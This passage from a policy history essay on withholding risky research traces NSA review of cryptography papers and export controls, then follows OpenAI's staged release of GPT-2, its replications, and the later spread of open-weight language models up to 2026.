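An advisory committee to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much of this research, objected on narrower grounds. It was willing for researchers to inform the NSA of their results, but not to submit papers for approval. In the committee's view, the agency could go to court if it wanted to stop a paper. But because the NSA had no veto, an author who submitted a paper and ignored the reply had done little more than inform the agency. The Christian Science Monitor sided with the committee in *A 'threat' to free research* and warned that secrecy might spread from mathematics to other basic sciences.

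### What the review caught

According to Wallerstein, the NSA handled about 46 papers in the early period, thought two of them had implications for national security, and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. In 1983, Landau counted 35 papers, with "minor changes" to two. Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019) gives a total of 25 papers by 1982. The totals differ, but the NSA asked for very little by any of these counts.

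Pierce nevertheless called the scheme a failure in 1984, saying that researchers had largely ignored it. That seems too strong, because the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 in under two years would be about a quarter of them or more. But participation was patchy. MIT routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography research. The main society for computer scientists encouraged its authors to submit papers but did not ask whether they had, and the American Mathematical Society passed on the NSA's request without endorsing it.

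The NSA also had doubts. It disliked the precedent, and it worried that because it would be reviewing papers already under consideration at journals, a "blockbuster" paper reporting a major breakthrough might get through before anybody noticed. This was a serious weakness, because catching such papers was the main purpose of the review. A similar failure had arguably already happened at the funding stage. The NSA used to review applications for NSF grants, and it approved the one that funded Rivest's work on RSA. According to the agency's own history, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

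Wallerstein thought that three unusual features of cryptography made the arrangement possible:

- The field was tiny. It had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another.
- The agency that cared about the papers was technically competent. The NSA used cryptography every day, so it could tell whether a result mattered.
- Few papers caused any problem.

Wallerstein warned that other sciences lacked these features, which made it much harder for the government to judge the danger of a single paper. The NSF's advisers, however, thought that cryptography threatened national security no more than many other areas of basic research, and that it stood out because one agency had controlled it for nearly thirty years.

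The field did not stay small. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Inman recalled that the review ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied so fast. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described the procedure as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. Both accounts could be right if the NSA kept accepting papers after most authors had stopped sending them.

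The review kept almost no knowledge secret. It led to small changes in two papers, and the most important results were public before it started. It probably calmed people down. Foley writes that academics were mostly content for the rest of the 1980s, and the NSA got an early look at some of their work without a court fight. Journals considered the papers during the review, so authors lost hardly any time, unlike Fouchier and Kawaoka.

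The agency meanwhile paid more attention to research funding and technical standards. A standard could shape what millions of people used, a much wider effect than reviewing the papers of a few dozen authors. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted for its own unclassified information and banks used widely. Declassified documents show that the NSA tried to get the key shortened from 64 bits to 48, and that it and IBM settled on 56. Inman later said the aim was to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country that made a dedicated effort to break the code. Some of the NSA's other suggestions seem to have made DES stronger.

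### Controlling products instead of papers

Diffie and Landau (2000) argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the government soon realised it could not control research but could still use export controls to influence which products people used.

The United States had two systems for licensing exports. The Commerce Department handled goods with both civilian and military uses, and it considered whether foreign buyers could get the same thing elsewhere. The State Department handled munitions, which included most encryption. An exporter of munitions needed a separate licence for each sale, and the licence had to name the actual customer. Getting one could take months, and a company selling through dealers often did not know who the customer would be. The munitions law also allowed officials to block an export they thought unwise, even when the buyer could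 easily get something equivalent from another country.

Regulators tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength. This was hard because, as Diffie and Landau point out, a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the company RSA Data Security agreed that products could get quick approval if they used one of two specified encryption methods with keys no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and an ordinary personal computer of 1992 could try them all in roughly a month. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, so the same computer would have needed more than five thousand years.

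A month's protection was inadequate for medical records or a company's plans, but even weak encryption could be a nuisance to an intelligence agency. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it can't do that if they are unreadable. The agency could record every encrypted message and try to decrypt it later as long as few people used encryption, but if many did, even with 40-bit keys, there would be too much to store.

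The NSA denied that these restrictions held American companies back. In written answers published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the agency said that it approved over 90 percent of the cryptographic products the State Department referred to it, and that it knew of no American company that the export rules had prevented from making or using encryption in the United States.

Both statements could be true, but the controls had their main effect before companies applied for approval. Companies had little reason to build a product that they expected the government to reject, so most of the products counted in the approval rate were already weak enough to pass. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could make a strong version of a product for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but that was expensive, the two versions had to work together,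 and foreign customers would notice that theirs was worse. Most American customers did not care enough about security to make the trouble worthwhile. Diffie and Landau argue that the controls therefore also reduced the supply of strong encryption inside the United States, although no law restricted its use there.

### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explaining why.

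Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision not to prosecute Zimmermann. MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code, the instructions programmers write, in a typeface that was easy to scan back into a file. The government did not challenge the publication. Courts give books very strong protection under the First Amendment's guarantees of free speech and a free press, and prosecutors would have had trouble explaining why Zimmermann should go to prison for something anyone could buy in a bookshop and carry onto a plane. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages to produce a legally exported copy of a newer version.

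Although this made the controls look absurd, they still had some effect. PGP reached people who were willing to install a separate program and learn how to manage keys. Most people used whatever encryption came with their computer or browser, and the companies that made those products had reason to comply with the controls because they had lawyers to advise them and foreign sales to protect.

### Bernstein v. United States

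Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him he would need a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

He argued mainly that source code is a language in which programmers communicate ideas, so requiring him to get a licence before publishing his code was a prior restraint on speech. American courts accept such restraints only with strict safeguards, including quick review by a judge. The government replied that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas it expressed. Unlike a paper about encryption, encryption source code can run on a computer after a simple conversion.

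Bernstein won in the district court, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's, which replaced them. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one. The decision was less of a landmark than is often claimed. The panel stressed that it was ruling on source code that scientists used to exchange ideas, and did not hold that all software was protected speech. In September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then changed the rules, and the rehearing never took place. A judge dismissed what remained of the lawsuit in 2003.

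The case left no binding decision on whether the government may require a licence to publish code, although people now cite it in arguments about publishing model weights. But the government's risk of losing in court may have encouraged officials to settle the matter by loosening the rules.

### The loosening of 1996 to 2000

The government made one more attempt to allow encryption while keeping the ability to read it. In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key but let government agencies keep a copy of the key for use with a warrant. Nearly everyone who sent in written comments opposed it. Foley notes that some companies were interested because the government could have allowed exports of encryption that it was able to read. But few customers wanted the chip, and in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a flaw in its design.

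Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent study, the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which recommended relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them. The panel of academics, lawyers and computer entrepreneurs also wanted encryption policy to get the same public scrutiny as other economic regulation, according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*. Unlike the members of the Public Cryptography Study Group, most of the panel's members held clearances and heard classified evidence. The panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do the country more good than harm, and that people could debate the policy sensibly without knowing the classified evidence.

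The rules then changed in stages.

1. At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Many of the same officials moved with it, and Clinton's order said that the existence of comparable foreign products was no reason to permit an export. Companies could sell 56-bit products abroad for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.
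2. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks and some other industries. A few months before, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.
3. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. People who published source code for free only had to notify the government.

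Landau (2014), in *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure*, notes that the NSA supported loosening the rules in the late 1990s, although the industry regarded the last step as a victory. The agency was also responsible for protecting American communications, which increasingly ran over commercial equipment. Online shopping and banking had made weak encryption a problem for far more people.

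### Did the controls fail?

Foley calls the American rules a failure, and they did fail to keep knowledge of cryptography from spreading. Anyone could read about DES and RSA, so foreign companies built their own products. But Diffie and Landau wrote that the controls had been "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography, even though Diffie had more reason than most people to want them to fail.

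It is harder to say how long the controls delayed strong encryption. Strong methods were public by 1977 and the government gave way in 2000, but most of those 23 years can't count as delay, because few people wanted encryption for much of that time. Inman recalled that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had expected, and that the damage was smaller than he had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Hellman added that even people who used good encryption often made mistakes that let an agency read their messages. Demand from ordinary users grew quickly with the commercial web in the mid-1990s, so the controls probably kept strong encryption from many people for something like five years.

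Inman's remark weakens the case for restraint as well as the case against it. If hardly anyone wanted encryption, publishing the research did less harm than the NSA had predicted, but the controls also deserve less credit for keeping foreign messages readable. Diffie and Landau thought that encryption also spread slowly because it was hard to build into communication systems and of little use until most people had it. Export control added to these obstacles, but it might have done much less if customers had been demanding security.

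The delay may still have been valuable. A few more years of reading foreign messages could have prevented an attack or helped in a negotiation, and the public might not know. Most people who can estimate the benefit are not allowed to discuss it, so outsiders see the drawbacks more clearly.

Lost sales were one cost, though perhaps smaller than the industry suggested. The National Research Council cautioned that ending the controls would not by itself guarantee foreign markets for American products. Poor security at home was probably worse. A 1981 study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had already argued that vulnerable civilian systems could threaten national security in the broader sense. In 1972–73, for example, the Soviet Union bought record amounts of American grain with the help of information from unencrypted calls to the Department of Agriculture. Inman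 came to much the same view, telling Corrigan-Gibbs that if he had to decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to protect companies as well as the government.

Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In the 1990s, engineers built weak, "export-grade" encryption options into the standard for secure web connections so that browsers and websites could communicate even if one of them had only weak encryption. Nobody needed those options after 2000, but many programs kept supporting them. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that could let an attacker make a modern browser and website use export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break. FREAK affected Apple and Android devices and many websites, including the NSA's. Careless maintenance was partly to blame, since programmers had fifteen years to remove the old code. Companies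 released fixes, and no large-scale abuse came to light.

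## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show?

OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-2 in February 2019 without being asked, unlike the scientists in the disputes over bird flu and cryptography, whom governments had asked to withhold work. It described the decision as an experiment. OpenAI was not sure that withholding this model was right, but it believed that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, and it wanted to give them a real case to debate.

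The experiment lasted nine months. Its value depends on what people did with the extra time and on whether other developers copied the approach.

### From February to November

OpenAI had trained four versions of GPT-2. The larger ones wrote more coherent text, so the company released them in order of size.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | Main things OpenAI still withheld |
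|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | The three larger versions, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million weights | The two largest versions, except from chosen partners, and most of the training data |
| August | 774 million weights | The full version, except from chosen partners, and most of the training data |
| November | 1.5 billion weights | Most of the training data |

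OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and many accounts still use those figures.

OpenAI decided to release GPT-2 in stages only after it had published the smallest version. It published that version in February with a technical paper and some code for producing text, and said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that the company revised its position in May, when it adopted the term "staged release".

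OpenAI said in May that the second-smallest version of GPT-2 was riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, and that many others could already train something similar. It had also considered how much human help the model needed, how much demand there was for harmless uses, and how soon someone else might publish a copy, though it was still uncertain about some of these factors. It began sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security, and it published a large collection of text generated by all four versions, so outsiders could study the full model's output without being able to run it.

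In August OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 half the size of the full model. It also published a standard legal agreement that other developers could use to share models privately. It planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the August version gave it reason not to.

OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019. It acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By then the delay could hardly have been protecting anyone, and the last weeks of waiting served mainly to complete the test case.

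### What OpenAI and its partners learned

OpenAI had worried about fake news, so it needed to know whether people would believe what GPT-2 wrote. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested this with readers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the first round, groups of 125 people read either a *New York Times* story about North Korea or a text GPT-2 produced from a two-sentence prompt.

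OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the newspaper. But a person had generated the samples and periodically chosen which ones to show, to imitate a real disinformation campaign. So the result applies to GPT-2 working with a human editor. It is weaker evidence about a program that floods the internet unattended, which was the more novel danger.

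The Cornell team then had readers rate three sizes of the model for credibility on a ten-point scale. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. Because the two largest versions scored almost the same, OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model.

The problem with this reasoning is that OpenAI was measuring the full model's risk against a baseline it had raised itself three months earlier, when it released the 774-million version. That earlier step, from 6.07 to 6.72, was more than three times as large as the step to the full model, and OpenAI took it while saying that the research made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. A developer that releases models in small enough steps can always say that the next one adds little. The comparison was still reasonable in November, because nobody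 could take the August version back, but it could not show whether the whole series of releases was wise.

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, found that people were largely unable to tell AI-generated text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. Brundage had worked on the release at OpenAI. In an article for Brookings, a think tank, the study's Cornell researchers noted that readers often spotted errors of grammar or fact and believed the story anyway. They also warned against taking too much comfort from the finding about policy views, because the Russian organisation behind much of the misinformation in the 2016 US election wanted to entrench people's attitudes rather than change them.

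#### Detection

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, websites could filter it out and the release would matter less. In August OpenAI put the accuracy of existing methods in the low to mid-90s percent range, and thought a working system would need at least 99.9 percent. By November it had built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms because people write so much. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing would flag 50,000 out of a million genuine posts. At 0.1 percent, it would still flag 1,000. OpenAI concluded that websites would also need human judgment and other information, such as data about the account that posted the text. It found that larger models were harder to detect and expected the problem to get worse.

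OpenAI also published the detector, although people who wanted to evade detection could then use it to practise. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe soon proposed a framework for judging publications that, like this one, help both attackers and defenders.

#### Misuse

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist writing. The copies could then produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2, but not that any of them wanted to or that it would have served them better than writing their own material.

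By November, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It conceded that it could not know about every threat. Misuse was also hard to notice, since neither readers nor software could reliably recognise GPT-2's text. The finding is decent evidence that there was no conspicuous wave of abuse, but it does little to rule out quiet misuse by a few competent people.

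### Who followed and who published

Several developers did limit what they released. In May 2019 Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for language models, released a chatbot based on GPT-2 but decided not to release a large version. Crootof notes that Hugging Face also described how people could misuse the system and suggested ways to spot misleading chatbots. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-weight version of its own text generator, on the grounds that it was "equivalent in size" to what others had already released. This restraint was limited, because the same reasoning would allow a larger release as soon as any other developer published a larger model.

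Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI produced the most developed imitation of GPT-2's staged release. They built Grover, a model that both wrote and detected fake news articles, and published its code and smaller versions. They shared the largest version only with research teams that applied, and more than 30 teams received it. They later dropped the application requirement.

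Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's developers, argued for wider sharing in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could build a better one. The existing models were also hard to steer, so an operation that needed its articles to convey a particular message would still have to employ many people. Defenders needed a strong generator to study, and Grover was itself one of the best detectors.

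Zellers also argued that the danger was limited because Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 percent accuracy, and recognise GPT-2's with 96 percent. OpenAI had found similar figures inadequate, but it had a different purpose in mind. A researcher can learn a lot from a detector that is right 19 times out of 20, but a social network that used it on every post would get more false alarms than its staff could handle.

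Zellers was also unhappy with the vetting, because checking each applicant took time and his team had invented the rules by itself. Another group with a larger model might choose different ones. He wanted the field to agree on rules, and suggested that peer reviewers might vote on whether a model's weights should be public.

#### Leahy's replication

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained his own version of the full model. The work took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800, because a Google research programme gave him free use of most of the computing power. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July 2019 unless someone convinced him not to.

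Three OpenAI employees spoke with Leahy for an hour and did not change his mind. He changed it after a later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Leahy still thought GPT-2 was safe enough to release, but he came to believe that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers should be in the habit of waiting when a colleague raised a concern.

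In an *Addendum*, Leahy reported that the model he withheld performed significantly worse than OpenAI's, despite being nearly identical in design. It was apparently weaker even than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He knew this when he decided to withhold it, and he called the decision mostly symbolic. The clearest case of someone being argued into restraint in 2019 therefore involved a model that posed almost no risk. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which published the weights of its own language models.

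#### The developers who published

In August OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet released a full-size copy. It took this as a sign that coordination was "difficult, but possible". The conversations were awkward because they concerned unreleased systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. Some of the groups may also have had no interest in publishing, so the lack of releases is only partial evidence of cooperation.

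The coordination broke down within days, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, published a replication of the full model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues valued the computing time, which Google provided, at about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests.

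They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that they had shown it wasn't. They reasoned that if two beginners could copy it, many others could too, and that releasing their model would at least help people working on detection. They had tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers with technical questions but got no answer.

Partial releases had also made their job easier. They adapted Grover's published code and reused a component from the release of OpenAI's small models. Grover's training settings needed little adjustment. A staged release is meant to let outsiders examine a weaker system, but it can also give them many of the parts needed to build the stronger one.

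In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, slightly more than the full GPT-2. Users could start with a web address to get text resembling what that website might publish. This was close to the control that Zellers had said propagandists lacked. By the end of the month, minimaxir (2019) had written a guide to running CTRL cheaply on rented computers and was testing whether invented web addresses could make it produce the fake news that had worried OpenAI.

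OpenAI therefore kept its own full model back for nearly nine months, but the public had a comparable one after about six.

### The charges of hype and pretext

Some critics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. Others suspected that it was using safety as an excuse to stop sharing its work, and suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". One researcher saw no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared and called the refusal to release it "malicious BS", according to the encyclopedia article *GPT 2*. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an open letter asking for the full model. It compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, arguing that Photoshop had not ruined society because everyone knew that people could fake pictures. On this view, wide access to a tool protects people because they learn to doubt what it can fake.

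OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider misuse before they released anything. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed about as much as most papers in the field do. It also argued that a program able to write unlimited, human-quality propaganda would be harmful, which it treated as a separate question from whether GPT-2 could do so. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out arguments for release without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have gone ahead, and called for experts from other fields to join the discussion.

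OpenAI answered the charge of exaggeration mainly by being open about its doubts. It also published samples, its reasons and, later, its partners' results. Crootof thought this was the right response to what she called the pretext problem. A developer can explain what a system does and its reasons for withholding it, and outsiders can then judge whether those reasons are believable. She added that secrecy also favours large institutions over small ones, and that sharing with selected partners reduced this problem.

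OpenAI gave GPT-2 away in November, which is good evidence that it had not been withholding the model for commercial gain. The release does not settle the complaint about publicity, because a company that wants attention can frighten people first and publish later. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), Marcus called this routine "scare, hype, release". He accused Anthropic of repeating it with a new model, and noted that several people credited on the GPT-2 announcement had moved to Anthropic.

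A company can want publicity and also be worried, so its motive is weak evidence of whether the risk was real. But delaying publication depends on goodwill, and researchers are less likely to delay their own work if they suspect the last company to do so was advertising.

### What one test could establish

The staged release showed that a developer could delay releasing a language model, study it in the meantime and persuade some others to do the same. A few of them, including Leahy, did so partly because they respected OpenAI's reasoning. This was new in a field where people expected to share everything.

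The staged release did not show that the delay prevented any harm. Nobody could compare the outcome with that of an immediate full release. More fundamentally, GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* observes that the harms OpenAI feared never materialised, and if a model does little damage after its release, withholding it for nine months cannot have prevented much. The warning may have made people more careful, but nobody seems to have measured this.

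OpenAI also never said in advance what result would have stopped the release. Readers found the text fairly credible, detectors fell well short of the target, and researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model, but OpenAI went ahead with the next stage each time. That may have been right, given how easily others could copy GPT-2. The experiment therefore tested whether a developer would wait, not whether it would abandon a release after bad results.

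OpenAI also gave up no revenue by waiting, because it had no product on sale in 2019. The case is therefore very weak evidence of what a company would do if a delay lost it customers or let a competitor get ahead.

Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought at the time that staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. This seems about right, and the ease of replication has become more obvious since. Willison (2024) pointed out in *GPT-2 five years later* that someone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

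Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, has also had second thoughts. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he recalled his "naive earnestness" and the group's very confident claims. He still expected the risks they had forecast to arrive eventually, but he thought people in the field had a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how badly. He wrote that this was a problem for anyone who used imagined future risks to justify present policies. He stood by OpenAI's recommendation that governments monitor the capabilities and effects of AI more systematically.

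### Attempts to make it a custom

In 2019 the machine learning researcher Stephen Merity complained that the field had no consensus about responsible disclosure. Several groups tried to create one over the next three years.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, co-hosted a dinner about GPT-2 with OpenAI and began a joint project on publication norms in June 2019. It issued six recommendations in May 2021. It advised authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, and research managers to consider harms early in a project and praise staff who point them out. It also advised conferences and journals to assess harms in peer review, with a separate process for the riskiest papers. These recommendations were voluntary and mostly concerned papers, although OpenAI had withheld model weights. In 2023 the Partnership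 advised developers of the most capable models to begin with restricted access, but it could not enforce this.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Authors who thought the requirement did not apply could say so. The next year the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed negative effects on society. But authors wrote the impact statements after finishing the work, when they were trying to publish it, and the NSABB had concluded that this was too late to start looking for problems. A company could also release a model without submitting a paper to any conference.

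*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that independent auditors examine models during a staged release, and that a neutral board choose who got early access. This was meant to protect critics, because testers picked by the developer may soften their findings for fear of losing access to its next model. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2, so the idea was a sensible improvement, but it remained a proposal.

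Staged release had mixed success. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some experts still recommended it, though there was no standard length for the stages and serious research on a model's effects could take months or years. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. The Decoder concluded that staged release did not catch on among the leading language-model developers. They instead tested each model before launch and added safeguards, and OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an interface it controlled.

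In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint principles for deploying language models. They committed to prohibiting misuse, reducing unintended harm and working with people the models might affect. To enforce the ban on misuse, they suggested filtering content, limiting how fast customers could use a model, approving applications in advance and watching for unusual activity.

None of these methods works once the weights are public. The principles included no rule about when a developer should keep its weights private, and all three companies later published the weights of some of their models.

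## How did models near the frontier become free to download?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and never published its weights. For the next three years, most people who released large language models were trying to give researchers something like GPT-3 whose inner workings they could study, and few of these models were near the frontier. This changed between 2023 and 2025, first because of a leak and then because companies chose to give away models that had been expensive to train.

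### Copies of GPT-3

EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy co-founded, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online and wanted to reproduce GPT-3. The group published a model with 2.7 billion weights in March 2021, one with 6 billion that June and one with 20 billion in February 2022. Anyone could download them and use them for any purpose. The volunteers relied on donated computing power and never built a model as large as GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

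Meta released a family of models called OPT in May 2022. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but Meta gave the largest, OPT-175B, only to researchers who applied, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Grover's developers had tried the same arrangement in 2019.

Two months later BigScience, a project of about a thousand researchers led by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights trained on a French public supercomputer. Users didn't have to apply for access, but the licence listed forbidden uses, such as spreading false information to harm people, and anyone who passed on a modified version had to include the same list. A developer can sue a user who breaks such a licence, but the licence doesn't help the developer find out what users are doing. The threat of a lawsuit is also unlikely to deter someone planning a fraud.

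OPT and BLOOM roughly matched GPT-3 in scale but came out two years later. Epoch AI estimates that by then OpenAI had used about six times as much computation to train GPT-3.5 as Meta had used to train OPT.

In China, Tsinghua University released its first GLM model in 2021 and the much larger GLM-130B in August 2022, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). Zhipu, the company behind the later GLM models, now calls itself Z.ai.

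### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta had trained them on an unusually large amount of text for their size, and it reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many weights. A model that small can run on a single graphics card. As with OPT, Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers for non-commercial work.

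This lasted about a week. On 3 March somebody on the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the models through a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but a file-sharing network has no central copy to remove. By the middle of the month a programmer had got the smallest LLaMA running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford University had spent less than $600 training a version to follow instructions. In June two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks.

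The LLaMA leak is the clearest test so far of sharing weights only with approved recipients, and the method failed almost at once. With so many recipients, it was almost bound to fail, because any one of them could leak the weights. The H5N1 researchers had also planned to share their full results selectively, but mostly with health officials who had little reason to pass them on, whereas LLaMA's recipients belonged to a field that was used to sharing its work openly.

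The leak gave the public a model about as capable as GPT-3 that was cheap to run and easy to adapt. Frontier models were still not free to download, however. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days later, and it was far ahead of any LLaMA model.

### Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1

A company that obeys the law can make only limited use of a leaked model. Meta removed this obstacle in July 2023, when it published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed businesses to use it. The licence still forbade a list of harmful uses, and companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which affected only Meta's largest competitors.

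*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier, which is generous given its test scores. The researchers ran four tests typical of the period and set the best result of that era to 100 on each. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and the largest Llama 2 averaged 39.9.

Mistral, a French start-up founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, published Mistral 7B in September 2023 under a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. It announced the model by posting a file-sharing link, which was how the leaked LLaMA had spread six months earlier. A larger model, Mixtral, followed in December. In less than eighteen months, developers had gone from requiring people to request the weights, to restricting how they could use them, to releasing weights without either condition.

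These models were still fairly small, but in July 2024 Meta released a large one, Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used nearly twice as much computation to train it as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. On a general index of capabilities, Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. By this measure, the best open model matched the best closed one for about seven weeks. The gap reopened in September, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

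### The lead passes to China

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the last American model to lead the open-weight field by a clear margin. In December 2024, DeepSeek, a laboratory owned by a Chinese hedge fund, published DeepSeek-V3. It scored 132 on Epoch AI's index against 128 for Meta's model, although it took less than a tenth as much computation to train. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o.

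In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, under a licence with almost no conditions. Raschka puts it 130 days behind the closed frontier, counting from the release of o1-preview. Investors were alarmed that a company with so few resources had come so close, and shares in American technology companies fell sharply. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did any economically valuable work with R1. This is probably an exaggeration, but they are right that a high score does not make a model a useful product.

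Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, restricted the use of its first Qwen models, released in 2023, but from mid-2024 it released most Qwen models without restrictions. It also published them in many sizes, including small ones that a student or start-up could afford to run and retrain. Qwen2.5-72B performed nearly as well as GPT-4o, with about a sixth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B.

Meta responded in April 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 134 on the October 2025 version of Epoch AI's index, two points below an update of DeepSeek-V3 released twelve days earlier. That difference is within the margin of error, but Meta had needed to regain its lead and had not done so.

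In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion, its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. The company had once hesitated to release GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights, but after running its own safety tests, it released about 120 billion with no restrictions on use. It kept its stronger model, GPT-5, closed. GPT-5 came out two days later and scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, against 141 for gpt-oss-120b. A Qwen model released that July had scored 146, so OpenAI did not take the open-weight lead back from China.

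### The models of 2026

DeepSeek published V4 in April 2026 in a large version, Pro, and a cheaper one, Flash. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, almost 1,900 times as many as GPT-2. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software it had used for training. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the weights as 1.56 terabytes, more than many laptops can store.

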